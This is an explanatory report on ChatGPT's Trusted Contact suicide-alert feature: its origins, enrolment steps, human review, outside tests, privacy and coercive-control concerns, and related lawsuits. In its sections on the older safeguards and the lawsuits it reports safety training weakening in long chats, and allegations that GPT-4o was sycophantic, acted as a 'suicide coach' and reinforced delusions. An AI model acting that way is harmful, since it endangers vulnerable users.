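# ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: how it is set up and how it sends alerts

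## From crisis-line referrals to a planned alert, August 2025 to April 2026

Trusted Contact is an optional ChatGPT setting that lets an adult name one other adult who may get a message if the user's conversations suggest a serious risk of suicide. OpenAI began rolling it out on 7 May 2026 and described it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact first has to accept an invitation. After that, if software scanning the user's conversations detects signs of serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests reaching out to them first. Trained staff then read the conversation and decide whether to send an alert. The alert briefly tells the contact that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes nothing the user wrote.

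A crisis line is a service that people in distress can call or text to reach someone trained to help. The United States has 988, the United Kingdom has Samaritans, and findahelpline.com lists services elsewhere. When an adult wrote about suicide before Trusted Contact existed, ChatGPT did little more than refer them to one of these lines. The user could ignore the referral, and OpenAI described no way of telling anyone else.

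### The older safeguards and where they failed

*Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, described ChatGPT's existing protections for people at risk. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language instead. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, blocked replies that broke the safety rules, with stricter blocking for minors and people who had not logged in. ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions. When someone expressed suicidal intent, the model was supposed to encourage professional help and give the crisis line for that person's country.

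All of this happens inside the conversation, so it depends on the software detecting the danger every time, and OpenAI admitted that it did not. Some content got through because the classifiers underestimated how serious it was. The larger problem was long conversations, because as they grow, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and correctly gets a hotline number, but many messages later gets an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Someone who confides in a chatbot night after night builds up the kind of long conversation in which the safeguards become less reliable.

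Two months later OpenAI reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. Clinicians who compared answers to hard prompts about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. These gains are measured against OpenAI's own description of a good answer, and the clinicians who rated answers across the project agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

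Four days before OpenAI published its figures, Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, reported less favorable results from its own test. It found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but still struggled in extended ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios or tried out different personas. Both results may be right, since they come from different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, but neither supports relying on the chatbot's replies alone.

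### Two ideas for bringing in another person

Two of the plans in OpenAI's August 2025 post involved people the user already knows. The first would let users message or call saved emergency contacts, friends or relatives with one click, with suggested wording to help them start. The second would let users opt in to having ChatGPT itself reach out to a designated contact "in severe cases."

OpenAI listed the shortcut and the opt-in under one heading, but they work very differently. The shortcut makes it easier to contact someone, but the user decides in the moment whether to do so. If the software misjudges the situation, the worst result is an unneeded suggestion. With the opt-in, the user decides in advance, perhaps months before, and the company later judges whether to send an alert. That requires a way to detect severe cases, a threshold for alerts, and some tolerance for telling a friend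 or parent about a crisis that isn't happening. The opt-in could also help a person who would never use the shortcut. Trusted Contact is mostly the opt-in, though it keeps part of the shortcut idea by including suggested conversation starters in its warning to the user.

The post also raised the possibility of letting teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with their parents' oversight. It described plans for one-click access to emergency services and possibly a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis became acute.

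When OpenAI detected users planning to harm other people, it passed their conversations to a small team that could ban the account and, if the team saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, "to respect people's privacy." Human review, in which trained staff read a flagged conversation and decide what to do next, therefore already existed in August 2025, but OpenAI described it only for threats to others.

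For adults, OpenAI's policy on police appears unchanged. In its fullest later statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April 2026, the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users who may harm themselves, it described crisis resources, encouragement to turn to professionals or loved ones, and, in the most serious cases, a direction to seek emergency help. OpenAI announced no change to the policy, but it also did not repeat the sentence from August 2025, so the evidence is weaker than a renewed commitment would be. The policy for teenagers is less settled, as the parent alerts described below show.

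The April post also describes OpenAI's automated monitoring in more detail. This software, which includes classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scans conversations for signs of serious risk and flags some for human review. OpenAI said it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. Reviewers therefore look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behavior over time. OpenAI was writing mainly about violence, but the same reasoning applies to suicide, because a novelist, a grieving friend and a person in danger can type very similar sentences.

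### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimate of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

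OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At 900 million, 0.15% is 1.35 million people a week. Press reports at the time of the estimate had drawn similar conclusions, including ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

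To get the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what such conversations look like, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It then measured how often conversations in ordinary ChatGPT traffic matched. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that it could change materially as the definitions and methods matured. Because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement change the estimate a lot. The estimate is also based on what people typed, which is an indirect sign of how much danger they were in.

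A footnote to the post explains a difficulty that matters for any alert. OpenAI faces a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system catches. OpenAI compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It published neither its precision nor its recall, but invented numbers show the size of the problem. Take a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk, and a detector that catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of everybody else:

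- It correctly flags 1,485 people.
- It wrongly flags 9,985 people, 1% of the remaining 998,500.
- Only about one flag in eight concerns someone at risk.

If a company messaged a user's mother after every such flag, most of the alerts would be about people who were not at serious risk. Human review is meant to remove these false alarms, but it takes time and means that a stranger reads the conversation.

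### Parent alerts, September 2025

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls, which included a notification to a parent whose teenager may be in danger. This was OpenAI's first alert to pass from software to a reviewer and then to someone outside the company. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and OpenAI's later help pages describe the steps.

Parent alerts work only if the parent's and teenager's ChatGPT accounts are linked. A parent or guardian invites the teenager to link accounts, or the teenager invites the parent, and the other person accepts. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does so.

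Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI's systems look for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm. If they find any, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls*, a column based partly on an interview with Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, adds that the reviewers are full-time employees. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and judged it better to alert a parent than "to stay silent."

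The parent does not see the conversation because, as Platformer pointed out, a gay teenager may be in despair partly because the family is unsupportive, and passing on the exact words could make things worse. At launch, parents could ask OpenAI for further information, such as when the conversations took place. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says that support staff cannot give parents a transcript.

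In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it "very reasonable" for the company to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and it cannot reach the parents, Fox News reported. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out when and how to contact police or other emergency services, for example when it detects an imminent threat to life and cannot reach a parent. The current help page does not describe such a step. There, OpenAI advises parents to call emergency services themselves if they believe their child is in immediate danger. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted the process Altman had in mind.

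Outsiders first checked how quickly alerts reached parents. In October 2025, Common Sense Media reported that the alerts "frequently arrived over 24 hours later," too late in a real crisis. Its announcement did not give the number of trials.

A larger test followed between July and September 2026, around the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, a package of teenage settings. For Common Sense Media's report *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent account. They then played fictional teenagers who talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the conversations triggered a parent alert, for which OpenAI's target time is one hour.

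Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, four in total:

| Test account | Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource | Parent alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August 2026 launch | 541 of 990 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| After the launch | 251 of 450 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

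Neither alert sent after the launch included the time of the conversation that triggered it, and neither was repeated as the worrying conversations continued.

Common Sense Media concluded that an alert seems to depend more on the account's accumulated history than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and discloses a crisis for the first time may get no more protection than a brand-new user. The evidence for that explanation is weak, though. The test produced only four alerts, all from accounts on paid plans, while the accounts that produced none were on the free tier. OpenAI also replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before any alert can go out. Some of the accounts without alerts had not been linked that long, but others had, so the delay does not fully explain the result. The test does show that explicit talk of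 suicide on a linked account can go an hour or more without a parent being notified. In the organization's reviews of AI mental health apps made for teenagers, a similar disclosure had led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI has kept adding to the parent alerts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* shows that by August 2026 they also covered teenagers whose accounts the company had banned over conversations about violence. The current help page also lists signs of disordered eating. Adults had nothing comparable until May 2026.

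### The lawsuits and the February 2026 promise

The August 2025 post came out on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), although Character.AI, another chatbot maker, had faced a similar one the year before. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him.

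Fortune (2025) reported that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations, that the chatbot had mentioned it 1,275 times in its replies, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. If those counts hold up in court, OpenAI was already detecting self-harm content in his conversations. At the time, however, the company described no process for sending self-harm flags to a reviewer, let alone a parent.

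OpenAI denies responsibility. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it argued in its court answer that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It also pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company offered the family its sympathy and wrote that the complaint had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it called "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, reject that account. They accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users, according to The Decoder.

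The misuse argument is in tension with the August post. A rule against asking for self-harm advice makes the user responsible for not asking, but OpenAI had just explained that its safeguards were supposed to catch such requests and sometimes stopped doing so in long conversations. It is for the court to decide how much weight to give each fact.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California state courts on behalf of six adults and one 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, and claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic." Ortutay (2025), in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, also reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking"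 and said it was reviewing the filings.

The other three plaintiffs survived. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) lists the harms they allege they suffered after ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, including involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their careers. One of them, Alan Brooks, a 48-year-old from Ontario, says he had no earlier mental illness. An alert about suicide risk would not obviously have helped in a case like his. Of the seven cases, an adult alert is meant for situations like those of the three adults who died, and it could have applied only if they had chosen to name someone.

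On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco ordered the California cases coordinated, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before a single judge, who can deal once with the evidence and legal questions they share, but it does not decide who is right. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, including the Raines', while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and noted that they would be paused until a trial judge was assigned. The proceeding's official title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, fits the plaintiffs' argument that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product, which National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)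 explains.

OpenAI announced the adult feature on 27 February 2026, four weeks after the order, in the same post in which it told the public about the coordination. It wrote that it would "soon" introduce a trusted contact feature through which adults could designate someone to receive notifications "when they may need additional support." It also disclosed that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases, and asked readers to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court. The public record does not show whether the lawsuits led to the feature. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but OpenAI maintains that it works on safety independently of any litigation.

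OpenAI's one-sentence promise left many questions open. Futurism, a technology news site, asked whether only a plain statement of intent to die would trigger a notification, or whether subtler signs of mania or delusion would too. It said the feature could be especially useful to people who know they have a mental illness and want someone to watch for trouble. But it also said that many people tell a chatbot their worst thoughts because they do not want to tell a person, so they are unlikely to opt in to any system that may alert one. Futurism also asked what OpenAI would do when its software flagged an adult who had not named a contact.

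OpenAI repeated the promise in nearly the same words on 28 April 2026, and the rollout began nine days later. At launch, the alerts covered suicide and self-harm but not mania or delusion. OpenAI announced no new measures for adults who don't name a contact. They still get supportive replies, refusals and a crisis-line number.

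## Adding a contact and the one-week invitation

To add a trusted contact, the user fills in a short form in ChatGPT's settings. The person they name then has a week to accept an invitation. ChatGPT can send alerts only after that person accepts.

### Who can take part

Adults with personal ChatGPT accounts can use Trusted Contact in most countries and territories, according to OpenAI's main help page on the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not offer it in the shared workspaces that employers and schools run on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI directs anyone under 18 to parental controls instead.

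The contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and does not need a ChatGPT account. Each account can have only one contact, so there is no backup. OpenAI warns that the contact may not always be available and tells users not to rely on the feature alone for safety.

### The form, field by field

On a computer, the user clicks their profile name in the bottom-left corner, opens Settings and finds the Trusted Contact menu. On a phone, they tap their profile name and scroll to the app settings, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*. The launch post showed three screens: an information page, the form and a confirmation that the invitation was on its way.

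OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* lists what goes into the form:

- **Name.** OpenAI advises having the person's full name ready.
- **Email.** The form requires an address.
- **Phone.** The user can leave this blank, but OpenAI recommends filling it in.
- **Consent checkbox.** The user has to tick it before selecting "Save changes."

Under OpenAI's current instructions, the user enters the contact's details and must include an email address, so they cannot name a relative who has a phone but no email address. Adding a phone number gives OpenAI a second way to send the invitation and any later alert, which could matter a great deal if the contact checks email only once a week. Mashable's launch story, *ChatGPT users can now choose a trusted contact* (2026), incorrectly reported that the contact could share either a phone number or an email address.

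The checkbox can only record the user's own consent, because the other person has not yet agreed and may not know about the form. OpenAI also tells users to confirm beforehand that the person is old enough. It does not explain how it checks ages itself, but it tells contacts that it may remove them if they turn out to be too young.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried setting up the feature for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). She found the steps "quite simple" and the wording mostly easy to follow, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset.

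### What the invitation reveals

OpenAI sends the invitation by email, SMS, WhatsApp or in-app notification, depending on the contact details the user gave and whether the invited person has a ChatGPT account. Someone without an account, whose phone number the user left out, would presumably get only an email. Business Today's *OpenAI expands AI safety measures with Trusted Contact feature* (2026) incorrectly said that users had to send the invitation themselves.

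The invitation explains the role and gives the user's name and email address so that the recipient can get in touch. *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI's help page for contacts, lists "email address or phone number" instead, perhaps because some people sign up for ChatGPT with a phone number.

Anyone who reads the explanation also learns that the sender uses ChatGPT and wants somebody to know if they talk about suicide in a worrying way. Most people would probably rather tell the person themselves before a company does. A typo in the email address could send the same information to a stranger, and OpenAI doesn't describe any step for checking that the address belongs to the right person.

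To accept, the invited person opens the invitation, reads about the role and selects "Accept." They can decline through a link in the email, through a link on the page that the text and WhatsApp messages lead to, or inside the app if they use ChatGPT.

### Accepted, declined, expired or removed

The outcomes below come from OpenAI's help pages, including *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. Answers marked "apparently" or "presumably" in the last column are inferences from OpenAI's rules.

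| What happens | What the other side learns | Can the user invite the same person again? |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts within a week | The feature becomes active | No need |
| The person declines | The user gets a general notice that the person is unable to take part | No |
| The week runs out with no answer | The user gets the same kind of notice | Apparently yes |
| The person is ineligible, for example too young | The user gets the same kind of notice | Presumably, once the person is eligible |
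| The contact accepts but later leaves | The user gets the same kind of notice | OpenAI does not say |
| The user removes the contact | The contact gets a brief notice | Yes |

The notice to the user is deliberately vague. It says that the person is "unable to be their trusted contact at this time," that this can happen for different reasons, and that the user can choose somebody else. This lets a friend decline without sending an outright no to someone who may be fragile. But the user can't tell whether the friend refused or the email went to spam, so they don't know whether to remind the friend or drop the subject.

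If someone actively declines an invitation, the same user can never invite them again. This protects people from repeated requests, which is reasonable for such a serious request. However, OpenAI describes no exception for someone who pressed the wrong link, or who declined during a difficult time and would later accept. Because the rule applies to active refusals, a friend who is undecided seems to do better by letting the invitation expire, so that the user can ask again.

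The rule may also undermine the vague notice. A user who tries and fails to add the same friend again may guess that the friend refused, but they could not be certain, since OpenAI lists age as another reason adding a contact may fail.

Leaving after accepting is slower. According to the launch post, contacts could remove themselves "at any time," but they have to write to OpenAI Support and give the phone number or email address that received the invitation. Removal may take up to a week, and OpenAI does not say whether it would still send alerts in the meantime. If it would, an alert could go to someone who has already asked to be removed, while the user believes that the contact is still willing to help.

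### A worked example: the contact changes email address

The form doesn't let users correct one field on its own, although OpenAI said in its launch post that they could "edit" their contact. To change an email address, the user removes the contact, confirms the removal, enters all the details again and saves them. OpenAI then sends a new invitation, and the contact has another week to accept it.

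Suppose a woman names her brother as her contact, and he later changes his email address:

- **Day 0:** She fills in the form and OpenAI sends the invitation. It cannot send her brother an alert yet.
- **Day 5:** He accepts, and the feature becomes active.
- **Day 40:** She removes him and adds him again with his new address. Alerts stop until he accepts the second invitation.
- **Day 47:** If he has not accepted by now, the invitation expires. She has no contact until he, or somebody else, accepts a new one.

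The new gap lasts less than an hour if her brother accepts the second invitation within that time, or until day 45 if he takes five days again. In the worst case shown here, no alert could go out during the first five days or the seven days after the change of address, which is 12 of the first 47 days.

The first gap follows from OpenAI's rule that a person must accept before receiving alerts. The second is an inference from OpenAI's statement that the contact must accept again "for the feature to become active with the updated details," since OpenAI doesn't mention a grace period in which the old details keep working. OpenAI also doesn't say whether something the woman wrote on day 3 could lead to an alert after her brother accepted on day 5.

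The change could also confuse him. Contacts are notified when they are removed, so he may learn that his sister has removed him and then, minutes later, receive an invitation to the same role. If he takes the invitation for a duplicate or a scam and declines, she can't name him again. Calling him first would prevent this. If his old phone number still works, she might also wait to remove him until he is free to accept, because an alert could still reach him by text in the meantime.

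The waiting period matters most for someone who starts the set-up during a crisis. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. If that person fills in the form at night, no alert can go out until the contact wakes up and accepts the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People in focus groups run by Whiteside and her colleagues also liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. The participants were members of peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt.

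### Choosing someone and asking them

OpenAI advises users to pick someone they know well and see or speak to regularly, such as a relative or close friend. It should be someone they can be honest with and who will respond with care. The person should also be fairly easy to reach, and able to check in or help find further support. For example, a cousin nearby could be more useful than a best friend who lives nine time zones away and turns off their phone at night.

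OpenAI recommends talking to the person before sending the invitation, and suggests wording. The user might explain that they find it hard to ask for help when things are bad and that a message from ChatGPT would mean they could use a check-in, then ask whether the person would be comfortable with that. OpenAI also suggests agreeing on the form of the check-in, such as a phone call. For people who want to talk about how they have been feeling, it advises finding a private moment, making clear if they only want the other person to listen, and not forcing themselves to share everything at once. OpenAI says the guidance draws on outside experts but does not name them on the page.

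The conversation also lets the friend know to expect the invitation, so they are less likely to mistake it for spam or let it expire after a week. The user can check the friend's email address while they are talking.

Asking someone to be a contact is difficult, and some of the people who most need one will avoid it. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. She was not sure that a chatbot could help someone get past that belief and reach out. She also said that mental health providers are trained to work out with a patient who the contacts should be, which a bot cannot replicate. OpenAI's form collects the contact's email address, while a clinician might ask how a patient's father reacted the last time the patient told him something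 painful.

Lockman still saw the feature as another opportunity for human connection. Her objection applies most to people who choose a contact alone, and users who already have a therapist could choose with their therapist.

### Pressure from a controlling partner

The form accepts any adult with an email address, so a controlling partner could pressure someone to enroll and insist on being the contact. The domestic abuse specialists cited here show why this could be harmful, but they were not discussing Trusted Contact and provide no evidence that it has happened.

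An alert contains no chat content, but it still reveals that someone has talked about suicide, which is useful to a partner who wants to portray them as unstable. Natalie Dolci, a clinical social worker who has worked with more than a hundred clients on technology and coercive control, said survivors repeatedly describe being treated as if they were in a mental health crisis when they report abuse. *Privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a woman called Katherine who reported that her husband had hacked her phones and Wi-Fi. Police took her to a hospital for an involuntary mental health evaluation. In a dispute like hers, a message from OpenAI could look like independent confirmation of the husband's story.

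The arrangement could also deprive the user of a place to talk. Stephanie Love-Patterson, who heads the US National Network to End Domestic Violence, warned in the group's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* that survivors may ask chatbots "deeply personal and safety-sensitive questions", believing the answers stay private. She was responding to a court order that made OpenAI keep chats users had deleted. A user who knows that their partner is the contact has a further reason to keep quiet. The partner also takes the account's only contact place, which could have gone to a sister or a friend.

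Enrollment is voluntary, though. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, endorsed the feature in OpenAI's launch post and spoke of naming a trusted person while preserving the user's "choice and autonomy." The user also gets a warning before any alert, so they should at least know that the partner may hear something. And a partner who has the user's password can already read the chats, which reveal much more than an alert. The added risk is therefore greatest when the partner has power over the user but no access to the account.

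The obvious remedy is to remove the contact, which the user can do in settings without giving a reason. But OpenAI then notifies the person removed. It tells contacts that they might get this notice for different reasons, such as being too young or being removed by the user. A 40-year-old husband would know he wasn't too young, so he might suspect that the user removed him. The notice is useful because former contacts should not go on assuming that they would hear about a crisis. But for a user in an abusive relationship, it may make removing a contact more dangerous than adding one. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting users remove a contact without notifying them.

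*AI's Next Safety Test*, from the Australian think tank Per Capita, argues that OpenAI has studied how users become emotionally attached to ChatGPT but has not put the same research effort into physical danger or coercive control. The set-up instructions for Trusted Contact fit this criticism. OpenAI tells users to choose someone they can be honest with, but offers no advice to a user whose partner insists on being the contact.

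### Data about people who never signed up

The second objection concerns the contact's privacy. When the user saves the form, OpenAI receives the contact's name, email address and perhaps phone number before that person, who may never have used its products, has agreed to anything. It also records whether the contact accepted or declined the invitation, whether the invitation expired or was withdrawn, and whether somebody later ended the arrangement.

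OpenAI says it uses these details only to send and manage the invitation, record the answer, run the arrangement, deliver alerts and keep the feature secure. It may share them with affiliated companies and service providers that help run the feature. It may also share them with authorities or others when the law requires it or when OpenAI considers it necessary to protect rights, safety and security. The data may be transferred to the United States.

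OpenAI doesn't say exactly how long it keeps a contact's details. It keeps them for as long as it needs them to run the feature and manage the invitation or the relationship, and possibly longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, sets a general limit of 30 days, with exceptions, for erasing data after users delete it from their accounts. A contact without an account would have to request deletion through OpenAI's privacy website or by email.

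In countries where OpenAI needs a legal basis for handling personal data, it relies mainly on "legitimate interests." Under European data protection law, this basis lets an organization use someone's data without their consent if it has a good reason that isn't outweighed by that person's own interests. OpenAI says its reason is to provide safety features and protect the life and health of users and others. In rare cases where someone's life or safety is in grave or immediate danger, it may also rely on "vital interests."

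People who object can decline the invitation or, if they have already accepted, leave the role. That stops the messages but probably does not delete all their data, because OpenAI presumably has to record who refused whom to prevent the same user from inviting them again. European law gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and to ask for its deletion, and the privacy policy explains how to do both. The policy describes parent alerts but never mentions Trusted Contact by name, so contacts have to look in OpenAI's help pages to learn what happens to their details.

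The user shares only a small amount of data, similar to the details people give about relatives on an emergency contact form at a doctor's office. A doctor's office usually doesn't contact the relative until something happens, whereas OpenAI writes to the person right away and records the answer. If the user has asked the person first, as OpenAI recommends, the person at least knows why a company they may never have dealt with has their address.

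## From a worrying conversation to a human reviewer

Once the contact has accepted, nothing more happens until OpenAI's software flags a conversation. At launch, OpenAI described what follows in this order:

1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT shows the user warning. The user learns that OpenAI may notify the contact, and gets encouragement to reach out first, with suggested conversation starters.
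3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the alert. If they decide otherwise, the contact hears nothing.

ChatGPT warns the user before anyone at OpenAI has read the conversation, so the warning also reaches people whose conversations the software flagged by mistake. A human reviewer can still stop a mistaken alert from going to the trusted contact.

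The warning gives the user a chance to reach out to their trusted contact first. If a woman's contact is her brother, she might text him, "rough night, can you talk?" That starts the check-in an alert is meant to prompt, but sooner and in her own words. OpenAI doesn't say whether reviewers would know about the text or whether it would affect their decision. It also doesn't describe a way for her to cancel the review. She could remove her brother as her contact during the review, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that would stop the alert.

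OpenAI writes on its main help page that reviewers "may" review a flagged conversation, so some flagged conversations may never be read by a person. The company doesn't describe any message telling the user how a review ended. If the trusted contact doesn't call, the user can't tell whether reviewers dismissed the flag or the contact hasn't looked at their phone.

OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under one hour but has not published how often it does. It also does not say whether the hour starts when the conversation is flagged or includes the time needed to deliver the alert. OpenAI has the same target for parent alerts, and two of the four that Common Sense Media's testers received took longer than an hour. OpenAI may use different staff and software for adult alerts, so they could be faster or slower.

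The one-hour target is demanding because crises can happen at any time. Keeping even one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs. ChatGPT can keep answering while the user waits, and OpenAI says it will still suggest crisis lines or emergency services where appropriate.

### Self-harm or suicide

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that the software looks for talk of self-harm, but on the help page OpenAI writes about suicide instead. The two overlap, though some people hurt themselves without wanting to die.

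A 25-year-old whose Trusted Contact is his mother might have hurt himself on and off for years, never wanted to die, and told only ChatGPT. The launch post suggests that his mother could get an alert about the self-harm, but the help page suggests that she shouldn't, and he may have enrolled relying on the help page. If the software flagged him anyway, a reviewer agreed, and the alert followed OpenAI's sample, his mother would read that he had discussed suicide, which might be untrue.

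If the feature covers all self-harm rather than only suicide, it flags more conversations and staff read more private chats. But limiting it to suicide could leave out someone who writes about dangerous self-harm without mentioning dying.

OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may have narrowed the feature after launch or just chosen a different word. The help page is probably the better guide to current practice, since OpenAI updates it, while the launch post dates from May. The company's published test results don't resolve the question because they put suicide and self-harm in one category.

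### No warning, no review

On its help page, OpenAI promises not to send a conversation for human review or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning. This rules out secret alerts, such as one sent to a father about his daughter's conversation without her knowing that anyone has read it.

The promise also makes every alert depend on the warning reaching the user. Someone might type a frightening message and immediately close the app, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a warning that appears after they leave counts as received. If it doesn't, the process could stop for someone in despair.

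OpenAI's staff can read a conversation without telling the user first, although the promise could suggest otherwise if read literally and alone. In its April 2026 post on violence, OpenAI described trained staff assessing flagged accounts and mentioned no advance warning to the user. Such a warning would give a person who is planning an attack time to hide it. The reviewers can dismiss a flag as low risk or pass it on for more detailed review. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk using structured criteria.

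OpenAI's promise appears in the step-by-step description of Trusted Contact, so it most likely covers only reviews for this feature. Some conversations could fall under both systems. If an enrolled user writes about hurting himself and his former partner, staff could presumably review the conversation as a possible threat to her, even if he never sees the Trusted Contact warning.

It is less clear whether staff also read adults' conversations about suicide outside Trusted Contact. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) gave "threats to someone's life" as one example of the critical risks that OpenAI may pass to human reviewers. He listed plans to harm others separately, so the phrase could include threats to the user's own life. But he wrote this eight months before Trusted Contact existed and did not describe staff reviewing such conversations. The help page promise therefore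 protects users well against an alert being sent without notice, but much less against staff reading their conversations without notice.

### Risk that builds up over time

In early 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigations team looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages. The two accounts are compatible because software can label a message without anyone looking for the person who wrote it.

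By May 2026 OpenAI was working on the harder problem of detecting danger that no single message reveals. For example, a user might write on Monday that she doesn't expect to be around at Christmas, then ask on Thursday, in a new chat, how to find a good home for her dog. Software without access to the first chat would classify the second request as ordinary.

OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) on 14 May, a week after the rollout began. It describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give more attention to warning signs that emerge gradually within a conversation. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation.

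A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI says it keeps them "only for a limited time" and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. It doesn't specify how long it keeps them. The summaries are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalize its answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a summary, how much of the earlier context could be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take that context into account.

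OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. It measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

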